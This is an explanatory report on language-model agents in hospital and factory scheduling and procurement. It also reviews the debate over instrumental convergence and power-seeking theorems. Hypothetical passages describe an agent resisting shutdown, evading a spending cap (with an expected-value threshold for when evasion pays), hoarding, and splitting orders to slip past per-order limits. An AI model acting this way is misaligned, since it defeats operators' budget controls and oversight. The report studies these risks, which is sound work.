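# Language-model agents in hospital operations and factory scheduling, and whether they lead to open-ended planning

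## What did planning software do before language models, and what do agents add?

Operations planning means deciding where and when each task is done, and by whom, when capacity is short. Factory planners choose the order in which jobs go through the machines, hospital planners assign patients to beds and operating rooms, and supply-chain planners decide what to buy, how much and from whom. Software has supported these decisions for decades, mostly by computing a good answer to one precisely stated problem. Since 2024, researchers and companies have begun to connect language models to that software. The combined system takes instructions in ordinary sentences and, depending on its permissions, can run the calculation, change the inputs, place an order or write to a supplier.

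### Three planning problems

The standard textbook problem in factory scheduling is the job shop. A job is a customer's order or a batch of parts, and it consists of operations that must run in a fixed sequence, each on a particular machine. *APEX* (Grumbach and Görlitz, 2026), a paper on a scheduling system from the German company Qunevo, distinguishes the job shop from related problems by the routes that jobs take. In a flow shop, all jobs pass through the same stages in the same order, while in a job shop each job can have its own route. A flexible job shop adds a choice of machine for some operations. In each case, the planner must give every operation a start time so that no machine works on two operations at once and no operation starts before the previous one in its job has finished. On a real shop floor, a free machine may also have to wait for a technician to prepare it, and an urgent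 order can disrupt the day's schedule.

Bed management is a hospital counterpart. A bed manager matches patients from the emergency department, the operating rooms or other hospitals with beds that are free or soon will be. Some patients need a particular kind of bed, such as one in an isolation room or one with a heart monitor. Timing is much of the difficulty, because nobody knows exactly when current patients will go home.

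Procurement in hospitals and factories means deciding how much to order, from which supplier and when. An order that is too small or too late stops a production line or leaves a ward without gloves, while one that is too large ties up money and shelf space.

### The fixed optimizer

All these problems have the same form. An analyst writes down the variables, which are the quantities to be chosen; the constraints, which define the permissible combinations of values; and an objective, a number that ranks those combinations. For beds, a variable might equal 1 if patient i takes bed j and 0 otherwise. The constraints then allow each bed one patient and rule out unsuitable pairs, and the objective is the total hours of waiting. For procurement, the variables are the weekly order quantities. One constraint sets the stock at the end of each week equal to the stock at its start, plus deliveries,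 minus use, and the objective is the total cost of ordering, storage and running out.

A program called a solver then searches for the values that score best. In this report, a "fixed optimizer" is the whole system, which searches for the best values of listed variables under listed constraints and a stated objective.

The following constructed example is small enough to solve by hand. One machine has three jobs waiting at hour 0. Job A takes 4 hours and is due at hour 5. Job B takes 3 hours and is due at hour 4. Job C takes 2 hours and is due at hour 6. The machine cannot interrupt a job once it starts. The aim is to minimize total tardiness, where a job's tardiness is the number of hours it finishes after its due time, or zero if it finishes on time. The jobs take 9 hours in total and the last due time is hour 6, so at least one job must finish late.

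Write pⱼ for the processing time of job j, dⱼ for its due time, Sⱼ for its start and Tⱼ for its tardiness. The model is then:

- Objective: minimize the sum of Tⱼ over the three jobs.
- Tardiness: Tⱼ ≥ Sⱼ + pⱼ − dⱼ and Tⱼ ≥ 0, for every job j.
- One job at a time: Sᵢ + pᵢ ≤ Sⱼ or Sⱼ + pⱼ ≤ Sᵢ, for every pair of jobs i and j.
- No job starts before hour 0: Sⱼ ≥ 0.

Under the either-or condition in the third line, the solver must choose which job in each pair goes first. In constraint programming, one of the two main families of exact methods, the analyst can state this condition directly. In the other family, mixed-integer linear programming, constraints must be plain inequalities, so the analyst adds a large constant M and, for each pair, a variable y that equals 1 if i goes first and 0 if j does. The condition becomes Sᵢ + pᵢ ≤ Sⱼ + M(1 − y) together with Sⱼ + pⱼ ≤ Sᵢ + My. When y is 1,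 the first inequality requires i to finish before j starts, and M is large enough that the second always holds. When y is 0, the second inequality requires j to finish before i starts, and the first always holds. Here M = 9 is large enough, because all the work fits into 9 hours.

Three jobs allow six orders. Each cell gives the hour at which the job finishes, with its tardiness in brackets.

| Order | Job A | Job B | Job C | Total tardiness |
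|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 4 (0) | 7 (3) | 9 (3) | 6 |
| A-C-B | 4 (0) | 9 (5) | 6 (0) | 5 |
| B-A-C | 7 (2) | 3 (0) | 9 (3) | 5 |
| B-C-A | 9 (4) | 3 (0) | 5 (0) | **4** |
| C-A-B | 6 (1) | 9 (5) | 2 (0) | 6 |
| C-B-A | 9 (4) | 5 (1) | 2 (0) | 5 |

The best order is B-C-A, with 4 hours of tardiness, all of it on job A. Two sensible rules of thumb each produce an order with 5 hours of tardiness. Taking the job with the earliest due time first gives B-A-C, and taking the shortest job first gives C-B-A.

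A solver can reach the same answer without checking every order. Whichever job goes last finishes at hour 9. If that is B, it is 5 hours late, so every order that ends in B has a total lateness of at least 5 hours. If it is C, it is 3 hours late, and A and B, which then share the first seven hours, add at least 2 more. Once the solver has found B-C-A, with a total lateness of 4 hours, it can discard all four of these orders. In any order that ends in A, A alone is 4 hours late, so no order can beat B-C-A. Grumbach and Görlitz count this among the strengths of exact methods, which can supply bounds and, when the search runs to its end, prove that the answer is optimal. The shortcut matters because the number of possible orders grows so fast, from about 3.6 million for ten jobs on one machine to about 2.4 billion billion for twenty.

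Modern solvers are very good at scheduling. Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling*, review tests in which IBM's CP Optimizer handled job shops with up to about a million operations. They also report a comparison of four solvers on 332 job-shop problems, in which none was best overall. CP Optimizer and OptalCP proved more schedules optimal than the other two, while Hexaly, which mixes exact methods with local search, found the best schedules on industrial problems with tens of thousands of operations.

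### What lies outside the model

The proof that 4 hours is the best possible result holds only within the model. If a second machine were idle in the next hall, job A could run there while B and C ran here, and every job would finish on time. Or if someone called A's customer and learned that the truck does not come until hour 9, B-C-A would have no tardiness. The solver cannot find either solution, however long it runs, because no value of S, T or y represents a second machine or a phone call.

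The model also doesn't include the solver's shutdown. If an operator stops the program halfway, the search ends with the best order found so far. The model has no variable for whether the program is running, and nothing in the objective depends on this, so no schedule can score better by keeping the program on.

People have always done the work that the planning model leaves out. They collect the data, notice that a due date has moved, call the customer and decide when to ignore the plan. Grumbach and Görlitz describe a manufacturing case from Eriksson and colleagues (2022) in which the planning system took in new data once a day while conditions changed within the day, and employees repeatedly overrode its plans. In three older cases, from Kjellsdotter Ivert and Jonsson (2011), manufacturers struggled with poor data and depended on consultants to adapt the software. A good solver had not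 made any of this work unnecessary. Language-model agents now take on this work more than the search for a plan.

### Forecasts and learned policies

Machine learning entered planning well before language models did. In hospitals it mostly supplies forecasts. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of the US hospitals that answered a national survey used predictive AI within their electronic health records in 2024. Of those users, 67% applied it to scheduling, up from 51% a year earlier. A typical model estimates the chance that a patient will miss an appointment, and a clerk or a booking rule acts on that estimate.

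Learned dispatching policies go further because they pick the action themselves. A dispatching rule, such as "earliest due time first", chooses the next job whenever a machine becomes free. Instead of writing the rule by hand, engineers can train it by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error in a simulated factory that scores the results. In the three-job example, the simulator might subtract a point for every hour of tardiness. After many runs, the policy would favor C over A once B is done, since B-A-C results in one more hour of tardiness than B-C-A. Grumbach and Görlitz cite R. Zhang and colleagues (2026), who trained such a policy for jobs whose later route through the factory depends on events that nobody can know in advance.

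A policy of this sort is an intermediate case. Its training rewards choices that lead to better results later, so it has a kind of foresight that a simple rule of thumb lacks, and it can respond to a breakdown without a fresh search. But it can choose only from actions that the engineers listed beforehand. At hour 0 it can start A, B or C, and more training would not add the telephone call to those options.

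### Agents, tools, action space and horizon

The word "agent" is older than language models. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the common definition, a computational entity that perceives its environment, makes its own decisions and acts on them. A learned dispatching policy is an agent by this definition. The term "language-model agent" is narrower and means a language model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. *Foundation language models through the lens of manufacturing* (Aghaei and Ansari, 2026), a review of 84 studies, describes the same cycle of observation, action and feedback, in which the agent interacts with people, databases or other software.

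A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs tool access, meaning permission to call other software such as a solver, a bed board (the hospital's live display of free beds), an ordering system or email. Shared standards have made these connections easier to build, including the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to outside programs and data.

Suppose an agent has the same three jobs to schedule, with a solver, an email account and the right to edit due dates. It can run the solver and get B-C-A with 4 hours of tardiness. It can then ask A's customer whether hour 9 is acceptable. If it is, the agent can change A's due time from 5 to 9 and run the solver again, which reduces total tardiness to zero. It could also ask a subcontractor to take job A. The example shows only that these actions are available, and experiments are needed to find out whether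 a given agent takes any of them and does so well.

A system's action space is the set of all actions open to it at a given moment. The action spaces of agents and optimizers differ in how much of each action's effect someone has written down. This is a better comparison than size, since a solver with twenty jobs already chooses among billions of billions of schedules. The solver's model fully specifies the consequences of every schedule, in hours of tardiness. When an agent sends an email, the effect depends on the person who reads it, and the model does not specify what that person will do next. Email also gives an agent a possible way to influence its own shutdown, which a solver choosing schedules lacks. The agent could write to the person who intends to switch it off, whether or not it is likely to do so.

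The remaining term, horizon, can mean how far ahead a system considers consequences or how long it is left to act. For a fixed optimizer, the horizon is a number in the model. The APEX scheduler, for example, counts time in whole seconds up to a set limit and does not represent anything after it. For an agent, the two horizons can differ. An agent may run for a month and still handle each message without considering anything beyond that afternoon, so a long run is weak evidence that it looks far ahead.

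### From 2024 to 2026

Agents gained these abilities gradually, and most of the early steps were in research prototypes. Grumbach and Görlitz's survey of earlier work supports a rough chronology.

In 2024, language models mainly helped to prepare calculations. OptiMUS, by Ahmaditeshnizi and colleagues, used several agents to turn a verbal description into a linear or mixed-integer model, write the solver code and debug it. That same year, Xia and colleagues had agents test settings in a digital twin, a simulation of a particular factory that is updated with live data.

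By 2025, prototype agents were operating planning systems. Chat with MES, by Yuan and colleagues, accepted requests in plain language, then planned and carried out the corresponding operations on a manufacturing execution system (the software that releases work to the shop floor and tracks it) in a simulated garment factory. MASC, by Wang and colleagues, selected scheduling algorithms and coordinated them with observation and control, in simulations and in experiments with robots.

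Work from 2026 lets agents change the problem as well as run it. In September, Grumbach and Görlitz placed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra between a human planner and their scheduling program, where it could add rules, change objectives and compare what-if scenarios for a small synthetic factory. The scheduling program still did the numerical search. In October, Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues tested whether general-purpose language models could write a constraint-programming model from only a description and data. On six industrial problems, a single direct request produced a script that ran correctly without edits in 14.8% of cases. A team of agents that could look up the solver's documentation did so in 59.3%.

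That last figure is a large improvement, but two scripts in five still fail at the first attempt. This helps explain why, as the same researchers note, most agent tools in this field still rely on optimization models that people have already built. Ren and colleagues take a similar view of industry at large. They rank industrial agents on five levels, from those that assist with single tools to those that improve themselves, and judge current applications to be at an early stage, often tied to workflows that engineers have set in advance. They list long tasks among the agents' weaknesses, because a small early error spreads when the agent loses track of what depends on what.

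### How many organizations use them

The most reliable figures come from the US Census Bureau and cover all kinds of AI. In a survey supplement collected between November 2025 and February 2026, roughly 12% of manufacturing businesses and 20% of health care businesses reported using AI, according to Garcia Luna (2026), in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. These shares overstate the use of AI in planning. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the Census researchers' own account of the data, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 52% of adopting firms used AI in sales and marketing, while distribution, production and sourcing were among the functions least likely to use it. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%, so the sample is large but may overrepresent firms with something to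 report.

Counts of agents come from consultancies and industry partnerships, and they vary widely. In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from large organizations reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year before. That figure covers all business functions, and software coding accounts for a good part of it. For supply chains alone, MHL News' *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations* cites a Capgemini survey of 1,000 senior executives, which found that 22% of organizations had piloted or implemented agents, up from 16% in 2025. But a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the warehouse supplier Mecalux surveyed nearly 2,000 supply chain and warehousing professionals and found that 56% of organizations used agentic AI at large scale or in full integration. The samples and questions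 differ, and "agent" can mean many things in a questionnaire. The lower figure is probably the safer guide to supply chains, because it is less than half the other even though it includes pilots.

MHL News' *AI Will Make 25% of Warehouse Decisions for 50% of Companies* reports that, in the MIT and Mecalux survey, agents move inventory without human approval in 51% of the agentic uses respondents described, make commitments to customers in 22% and make financial decisions in 12%. By the respondents' account, some companies already let agents act on matters that no scheduling model contains, and companies are most cautious about financial decisions.

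This wider range of abilities is relevant to an older debate about AI safety. According to arguments for instrumental convergence, agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources and continuing to operate. Those arguments depend on the assumption that the agents do world-state planning, which means they choose actions by predicting which states of the world those actions lead to, and prefer some of those states to others. The three-job solver does this only for its one machine and nine hours. If a hospital or factory gives a language model that solver, an email account, a budget and a month to work in, will the model plan over states of the wider world?

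## What must a system be like for instrumental convergence arguments to apply?

The claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same things goes back to "The Basic AI Drives", a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He pointed out that all computation and physical action require space, time, matter and energy, and concluded that "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." The article *Instrumental convergence* on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses this passage as its central example. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its standard wording in "The Superintelligent Will". He wrote that some things raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, which implies that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping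 one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

Consider a hypothetical purchasing agent whose operator tells it to keep a hospital's wards supplied with gloves for the next year. A larger budget would let it order ahead of a shortage. If someone switches it off in March, it can't place orders in April. If someone rewrites its instructions in June so that it minimizes spending, the wards will probably end up with fewer gloves. The same reasoning applies to supplying steel rods or library books, which is why the argument is called instrumental convergence.

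An agent can seek survival or money without wanting either for its own sake. Arbital compares this to air travel. Nearly everyone on a plane has bought a ticket, and the explanation is that they wanted to go somewhere and expected the ticket to get them there, not that they have a drive to buy tickets. Likewise, an agent that always picks the plan with the best expected result will pick one that includes a bigger budget if such plans have the best expected results.

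A means can help an agent reach its goal without being part of the best plan. In Arbital's example, a $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveler to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one. Similarly, campaigning for a larger budget may take the purchasing agent more time than it saves, and ordering from the usual supplier may be the better plan. Arbital also presents convergence as a default, so people could build agents that avoid these means, but they would have to do so on purpose.

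### Turner's theorem

Bostrom's phrase "a wide range of final goals" raises the question of how many possible goals make it best for an agent to stay switched on. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) gave the first formal answer. It uses the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a policy picks an action in each state. An optimal policy earns the highest possible total reward, where a discount rate between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. Turner and colleagues hold the environment fixed and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

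Suppose an agent chooses once between shutting down and staying on. Shutting down leads to one end state, Off, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others, A, B and C. The agent remains forever in the end state it reaches, and its score is its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the end state's reward matters. If the four rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, which rules out ties, each end state is equally likely to have the largest reward. Staying on is therefore optimal with probability 3/4. If staying on gives access to n end states, the probability is n/(n + 1), which reaches 99% when n is 99.

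The theorem holds even if the rewards are not drawn independently. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Six of these put the highest reward on Off, and the other 18 put it on A, B or C. The proof uses the fact that swapping the rewards of Off and A turns any assignment that makes Off best into one that makes A best, so the assignments that favor Off can never outnumber those that favor staying on. In general, if one set of long-run destinations contains a copy of another set, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favor the larger set (given a technical condition about overlap). It follows that optimal policies tend not to end up in any one particular state. For example, a robot that can roam a room will tend not to stay at its center forever, though it may pass through. Because an agent cannot leave shutdown,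 optimal policies tend to avoid it altogether.

Turner and colleagues also define a state's power as the best reward an agent can obtain from that state onward, averaged over possible reward functions. If the toy rewards come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. Staying on therefore counts as seeking power. But the action that leads to more power is not always optimal for most reward functions. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

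How much does the result depend on its assumptions? The toy case can be altered to find out.

- The modeler decides what counts as a state. If the model distinguishes three ways of being off, for example after handing the work to buyer X, Y or Z, there are three end states on each side and the odds are even.
- The count treats every rearrangement of the rewards alike. A designer who deliberately puts the 4 on Off has picked one of the six assignments that favor shutdown, and the other 18 are then irrelevant.
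- The agent has to be farsighted. With a discount rate of 0, it compares only the reward of Off with the reward of the junction. If both come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be larger, and the tendency to stay on disappears.

The theorem also assumes that policies are optimal and that the agent always knows exactly which state it is in. Turner and colleagues caution that many real tasks are only partly observable, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They only conjecture that optimal policies would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

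Turner and Tadepalli later removed some of these restrictions in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Their version depends on whether a change of goal can redirect the agent's choice, even if the agent chooses imperfectly. Suppose that the toy agent looks at only two end states, picked at random, and takes the better one. Off is among the two half the time and is the better one in half of those cases, so the agent still stays on three times in four. An agent that picks one of the four end states blindly does the same. If it tosses a coin between "shut down" and "stay on", it stays on only half the time. The tendency to stay on therefore comes from selecting among end states, even when the selection is quite poor.

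Turner later doubted how well this mathematics applies to trained systems. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward in reinforcement learning mostly strengthens whatever computation came just before it. If training has never strengthened thoughts about seizing the button that dispenses reward, the agent has no particular reason to seize it. It may therefore be a mistake to infer what a trained agent will do from the optimal policy for its reward. He has since said that the paper on optimal policies makes this mistake "super strongly". He has also called it unrealistic to assume that the goals people might specify include every rearrangement of a goal, and has conceded to a critic that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He still accepts the theorems, but now reads them as results about agents that rank plans internally by their outcomes, for instance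 by how many diamonds each plan would yield. This sort of mathematics can't settle whether a given training process produces such an agent.

### Is a useful thing worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow objects to the word "implying" in Bostrom's definition, because having power can be valuable to an agent even when pursuing it is irrational. Being a billionaire might help Gallow with his projects, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values his time more than the money and might well fail. Any forecast of behavior needs a claim about what an agent will pursue, which doesn't follow from a claim about what would be valuable for it to have.

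To test the claim about pursuit, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. He proves that for any two options with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favor one and infinitely many favor the other. This alone does not refute Bostrom, whose claim was about what is likely, so Gallow also works out the odds. He finds that rationality biases the agent toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or offer more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. In one of his examples, stockpiling resources would only delay an agent whose sole desire is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible.

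The best reply, I think many defenders would say, is to change the errand. 

If the agent must deliver a quart of milk every morning for ten years, then a second supplier, a cash reserve and ten more years of operation become worth some delay on the first day. The milk example therefore counts against the argument only for short tasks. Assuming random desires may also understate an agent's reasons to acquire resources, since hospitals and factories give agents goals that money and supplies help achieve. But a defender who makes this reply is no longer predicting behavior without knowing the agent's goals. The prediction now depends on what the operator asked for and what training instilled. Gallow himself remarks that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary.

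### How much power, and at what cost to others?

The philosopher David Thorstad takes Gallow's distinction further in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) by separating three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

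Thorstad argues that the theorems do not establish the catastrophic claim. Turner's result covers avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, which falls short of gaining power over people. It does not account for what designers will do, and some of the dangers in such models may have simple technical fixes. Thorstad also finds it odd that the agents are supposed to be clever enough to defeat humanity, yet are modeled with simple reinforcement learning and have little or no understanding of why they should not do so.

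Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, discusses the informal argument that training will produce agents with the wrong goals. He grants that training can go wrong. One system, rewarded for the height of a red Lego brick's top, learned to stand the brick on end instead of stacking it. Another learned to collect keys when its task was to open chests. But he argues that these systems were simple, and that a slightly wrong goal is far from one that would make an agent accept the disempowerment of humanity. He also told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. It declined and gave moral reasons.

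This is a strong criticism of arguments for catastrophe, but much smaller harms would matter in a hospital. A purchasing agent that hoards gloves during a shortage, or withholds information from the manager who may replace it, would be an instance of ordinary Goal Pursuit. GPT-4o's reply is also limited evidence, because it shows only how one model answered a direct question about an outrageous plan. A long purchasing task may never raise the moral question so plainly, and a model can give the right answer in conversation and still act otherwise four hundred steps into a task. Experiments that give models business goals test this more directly. Thorstad and Arbital disagree less about the role of designers than it first appears, since both allow that people might build agents without these tendencies. Thorstad objects that others assume this is difficult without arguing for it.

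### Power as a range of choices

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the thesis against both critics. His agent faces a decision tree that ends in final outcomes, rather than a Markov decision process with reward over time. It maximizes expected utility, which is the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its utility function is random, in the sense that no outcome is more likely than any other to have high utility. Tarsney measures the agent's power by the set of lotteries (assignments of probabilities to outcomes) that it can bring about.

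If one option offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent with randomly chosen preferences is more likely than not to take it, since it loses nothing by doing so and may gain. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent takes it with probability 1, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival usually fits this pattern because, with a little idealization, an agent that stays on can do nothing and so get whatever would have happened had it been off. This supports Bostrom's claim about self-preservation without relying on a count of end states.

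But most real options involve trade-offs, and then they often can't be ranked by how much power they give. Consider a purchasing example adapted from a small case of Tarsney's proof, in which three suppliers compete for a contract. In one job, the agent can exclude one supplier, and the other two then have equal chances. In another job, it can favor one supplier, which then wins with probability 3/5, while the others win with probability 1/5 each. An agent that is content with anyone except supplier X is certain to succeed in the first job and succeeds with probability 4/5 in the second. An agent that wants only supplier Y succeeds with probability 1/2 in the first job and 3/5 in the second. The better job depends on the agent's goal, so ranking the jobs by power would not predict which one an agent with unknown goals would choose.

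Tarsney concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but may predict little. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because such power is better than nearly every other option. It may predict relatively little where many strong parties check one another and pursuing power is risky, as in the present human world. A hospital's purchasing agent is plainly in the second situation.

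A defender of the thesis can reply that the gaps in the ranking come from knowing nothing about the agent's goals. The hospital knows what it told its purchasing agent to do, so it can ask whether a higher spending limit would help with that. Some everyday options also come close to Tarsney's clear cases. An account with a $50,000 limit allows every order that a $10,000 account allows, unless the higher limit brings closer auditing or more paperwork. The thesis may therefore predict something about modest gains in budget or access, even if it predicts nothing about world domination.

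### From an incentive to an action

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has listed the conditions an AI system would have to meet before it would rationally try to take over the world. His list also covers milder behavior, such as interfering with shutdown or acquiring resources. It is more useful here than the general instrumental convergence thesis because it includes the steps between an incentive and an action.

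Some of Carlsmith's prerequisites concern planning. The system must be able to search for plans that achieve outcomes, compare them and carry one out. Planning must also drive its behavior in the case at hand, and Carlsmith notes that the ability to plan does not guarantee this. A language model might be able to write an excellent plan and still produce its next message without comparing the consequences of different messages. The system must stick to the plan long enough to complete it. Its search must also include the plan that involves gaining power, whereas a person sent out for coffee does not normally consider taking over the world to get it.

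The system must also care, at least in part, about causing outcomes in the world, and it must care about outcomes far enough ahead that it has time to gain power and then use it. A system that has to deliver coffee in five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would take longer. Carlsmith considers this time horizon a weak point in the classic arguments. Companies will want systems that make money over the next year, which gives those systems a reason to care about the next year, but not about the whole future of the universe.

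Even then, the system's incentives must favor the attempt. Carlsmith weighs the value of the best harmless alternative, the value of success, the chance of success, the system's aversion to failure and its inhibitions about the steps along the way. Thorstad's reluctance to rob a bank is an inhibition in this sense. As a rough formula, the attempt is worthwhile if

pS + (1 − p)F − I > N,

where p is the chance of success, S and F are the values of success and failure, I is the cost of disliked steps, and N is the value of the best harmless alternative.

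Suppose the purchasing agent could evade its spending cap. In this invented example, working within the cap scores 90, successful evasion scores 98, and getting caught scores 40 because the hospital then replaces the agent. With no inhibitions, the agent does better by evading only if its chance of success is above 86%. An inhibition that subtracts 5 points from both evasion outcomes raises the threshold to about 95%. As the chance of success approaches 100%, the penalty for failure stops mattering, and a small gain can be enough to favor evasion. According to Carlsmith, the classic arguments rely heavily on this last case, in which the AI can take over easily and by many routes.

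### Five conditions

Together, these sources suggest five conditions a system must meet for the argument to apply. The list is this report's own summary and does not appear in this form in any of them.

1. The system has an objective about outcomes. More budget cannot improve the result for a program that only forwards each request to the right buyer, because it is not trying to bring about any result.
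2. Some of its actions can reach power or resources. In the toy case, the agent could choose whether to stay on, and staying on led to more end states. Without such a choice there is nothing for the incentive to act on.
3. Its horizon is long enough for the gain to pay off. The milk errand fails here, as does the toy agent that looks one step ahead.
4. It has a predictive model that covers these gains. Arbital points out that a program will not see extra computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and does better with more.
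5. It chooses by those predictions. This is Carlsmith's requirement that planning drive behavior, and it is also the kind of agent to which Turner now thinks his theorems apply.

The argument applies to a system that meets all five conditions, but the system may still leave its spending cap alone because the attempt is risky or because training has given it strong inhibitions. Similar behavior can also arise without these conditions. According to Arbital, reinforcement can produce it without foresight if the system gets better results after gaining resources and training strengthens the actions that preceded those results. A purchasing agent rewarded for full shelves might learn to hoard this way. That would be a fault, but it would give less reason to expect the agent to find new means that training had never rewarded, such as resisting replacement.

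A fixed optimizer, such as the solver for the three-job example, meets some of these conditions in a narrow sense, since it has an objective and chooses by predicted consequences. But it fails the condition about power and resources, because no action available to it would gain it computing time, money or access. It also fails the condition about prediction, because its model doesn't include its own operation. Its horizon ends with the last job, but extending it to ten years would make no difference while the other conditions failed. A procurement optimizer is a slightly harder case because it does acquire things. It may build up stock ahead of a shortage, and if the analyst adds a variable for renting a second warehouse, it will rent one whenever that lowers the total cost. It acquires these resources as a means to an end, but only from a list that the analyst has written and priced. Its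 plan cannot include a larger budget unless someone has made the budget a variable.

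## What changes when a language model operates the scheduling software?

A language model connected to a solver only produces text. An ordinary program around it, often called a harness, finds the requests to run software in that text, carries them out and returns the results to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and identifies it as the core of every AI agent. The details of the loop matter for the five conditions because they determine what the system can access, how much it retains and where its objective comes from.

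### One pass through the loop

Suppose a planner asks an agent to reschedule the three jobs from the earlier example so that as little as possible runs late. The loop then runs as follows.

1. The harness builds a prompt, in which the planner's request follows the company's standing instructions, the list of tools and any notes on permissions.
2. The model generates a response, which is either a message to the planner or a tool call. Here it calls the solver and supplies the three processing times and due times.
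3. The harness runs the solver and appends the output to the prompt: order B-C-A, 4 hours of tardiness, all on job A.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt to the model, which may call another tool, for instance to check whether another machine is free.
5. When the model produces a message instead of a tool call, the turn ends and the planner is back in control.

A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and Codex resends the whole conversation with each one. Any information the model uses about today's shift therefore has to be in the prompt.

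Several people may have written parts of that prompt, so the agent has to piece together its objective from texts that may conflict, whereas a solver's objective is a single formula. Codex gives each item in the prompt a role, and ranks the roles from system and developer down to user. A factory could give a higher rank to a rule such as "never change a due date without the customer's consent", which should then override a planner's conflicting request.

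Every model also has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process in one call. When a Codex conversation grows past a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. For example, if A's customer accepted hour 9 for this week only, the shorter version might keep the new due time but omit that it applies only this week. A planner couldn't easily check for this, because part of the shorter version is encrypted.

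The agent has to save anything it needs in a later session to separate storage, usually a file. An early version of *MCP-Solver* (Szeider, 2025), which connects a language model to a solver, included a memo tool with which the model could record modeling strategies that had worked. Szeider later removed the tool to keep the system focused, since other software offered the same service. The AI company Anthropic has used structured files to carry work from one coding session to the next, in a team of three agents that planned, wrote and evaluated software over several hours. A scheduling agent could use such a file to find that job A runs late on every shift, instead of treating each delay as a one-off.

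An agent can also pass work to another agent by calling a tool. In OpenAI's *Handoffs*, for example, a customer-service agent passes on a refund with a tool named "transfer_to_refund_agent". Developers can instead let a main agent call specialist agents as helpers. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends this when the main agent should stay responsible for the final answer.

An agent can do more than its own tools allow by handing a task to another agent. A scheduling agent that can't buy anything may still obtain a second machine by handing the problem to a purchasing agent. The handover has to include the limits on the task. Developers can filter the history that the second agent receives, and if the filter removes the words "this shift only", the purchasing agent has no instruction to stop after one shift.

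### How software becomes a tool

With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), companies do not need to build a separate connection between each model and each program. Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024, and the Linux Foundation took over its governance in December 2025, according to *CP-Agent* (2025).

To make an ordering system available to a model, a company runs a small program called a server. The harness gets a list of tools from the server and passes it to the model. In the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry has a name, a description in words and a schema, which defines the inputs that the tool accepts. When the model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the harness sends the call to the server, which carries it out and returns the result.

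A tool called "place_order" might take an item, a supplier and a quantity of up to 500. If the model tries to order 800 boxes of gloves, the server rejects the call and returns an error message. The specification recommends passing such messages to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. The model might then order 500 boxes, or order 400 twice. Each order of 400 would pass any check on a single order, so a cap on total purchases also has to count what the agent has already bought.

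Orders often take several calls, for example one to open a basket and others to fill it. The July 2026 release of the protocol removed the sessions that linked one call to the next (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The server can instead return an identifier for the basket, which the model includes in every later call. An agent can therefore resume a half-finished order after the connection closes, as long as the identifier is still in its prompt or notes.

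Szeider's server gives a language model six tools for using a solver. They let it clear the planning model, add, replace or delete an item, view the whole planning model, and solve it. The server checks each edit before accepting it. After a run, it returns a status, the values of the variables and, for optimization problems, the value of the objective. An agent could enter the three-job problem line by line, get the order B-C-A and then test a variation. It could also replace A's due time with a later one. This would change only the working copy, not the company's records, but the solver would still report less tardiness.

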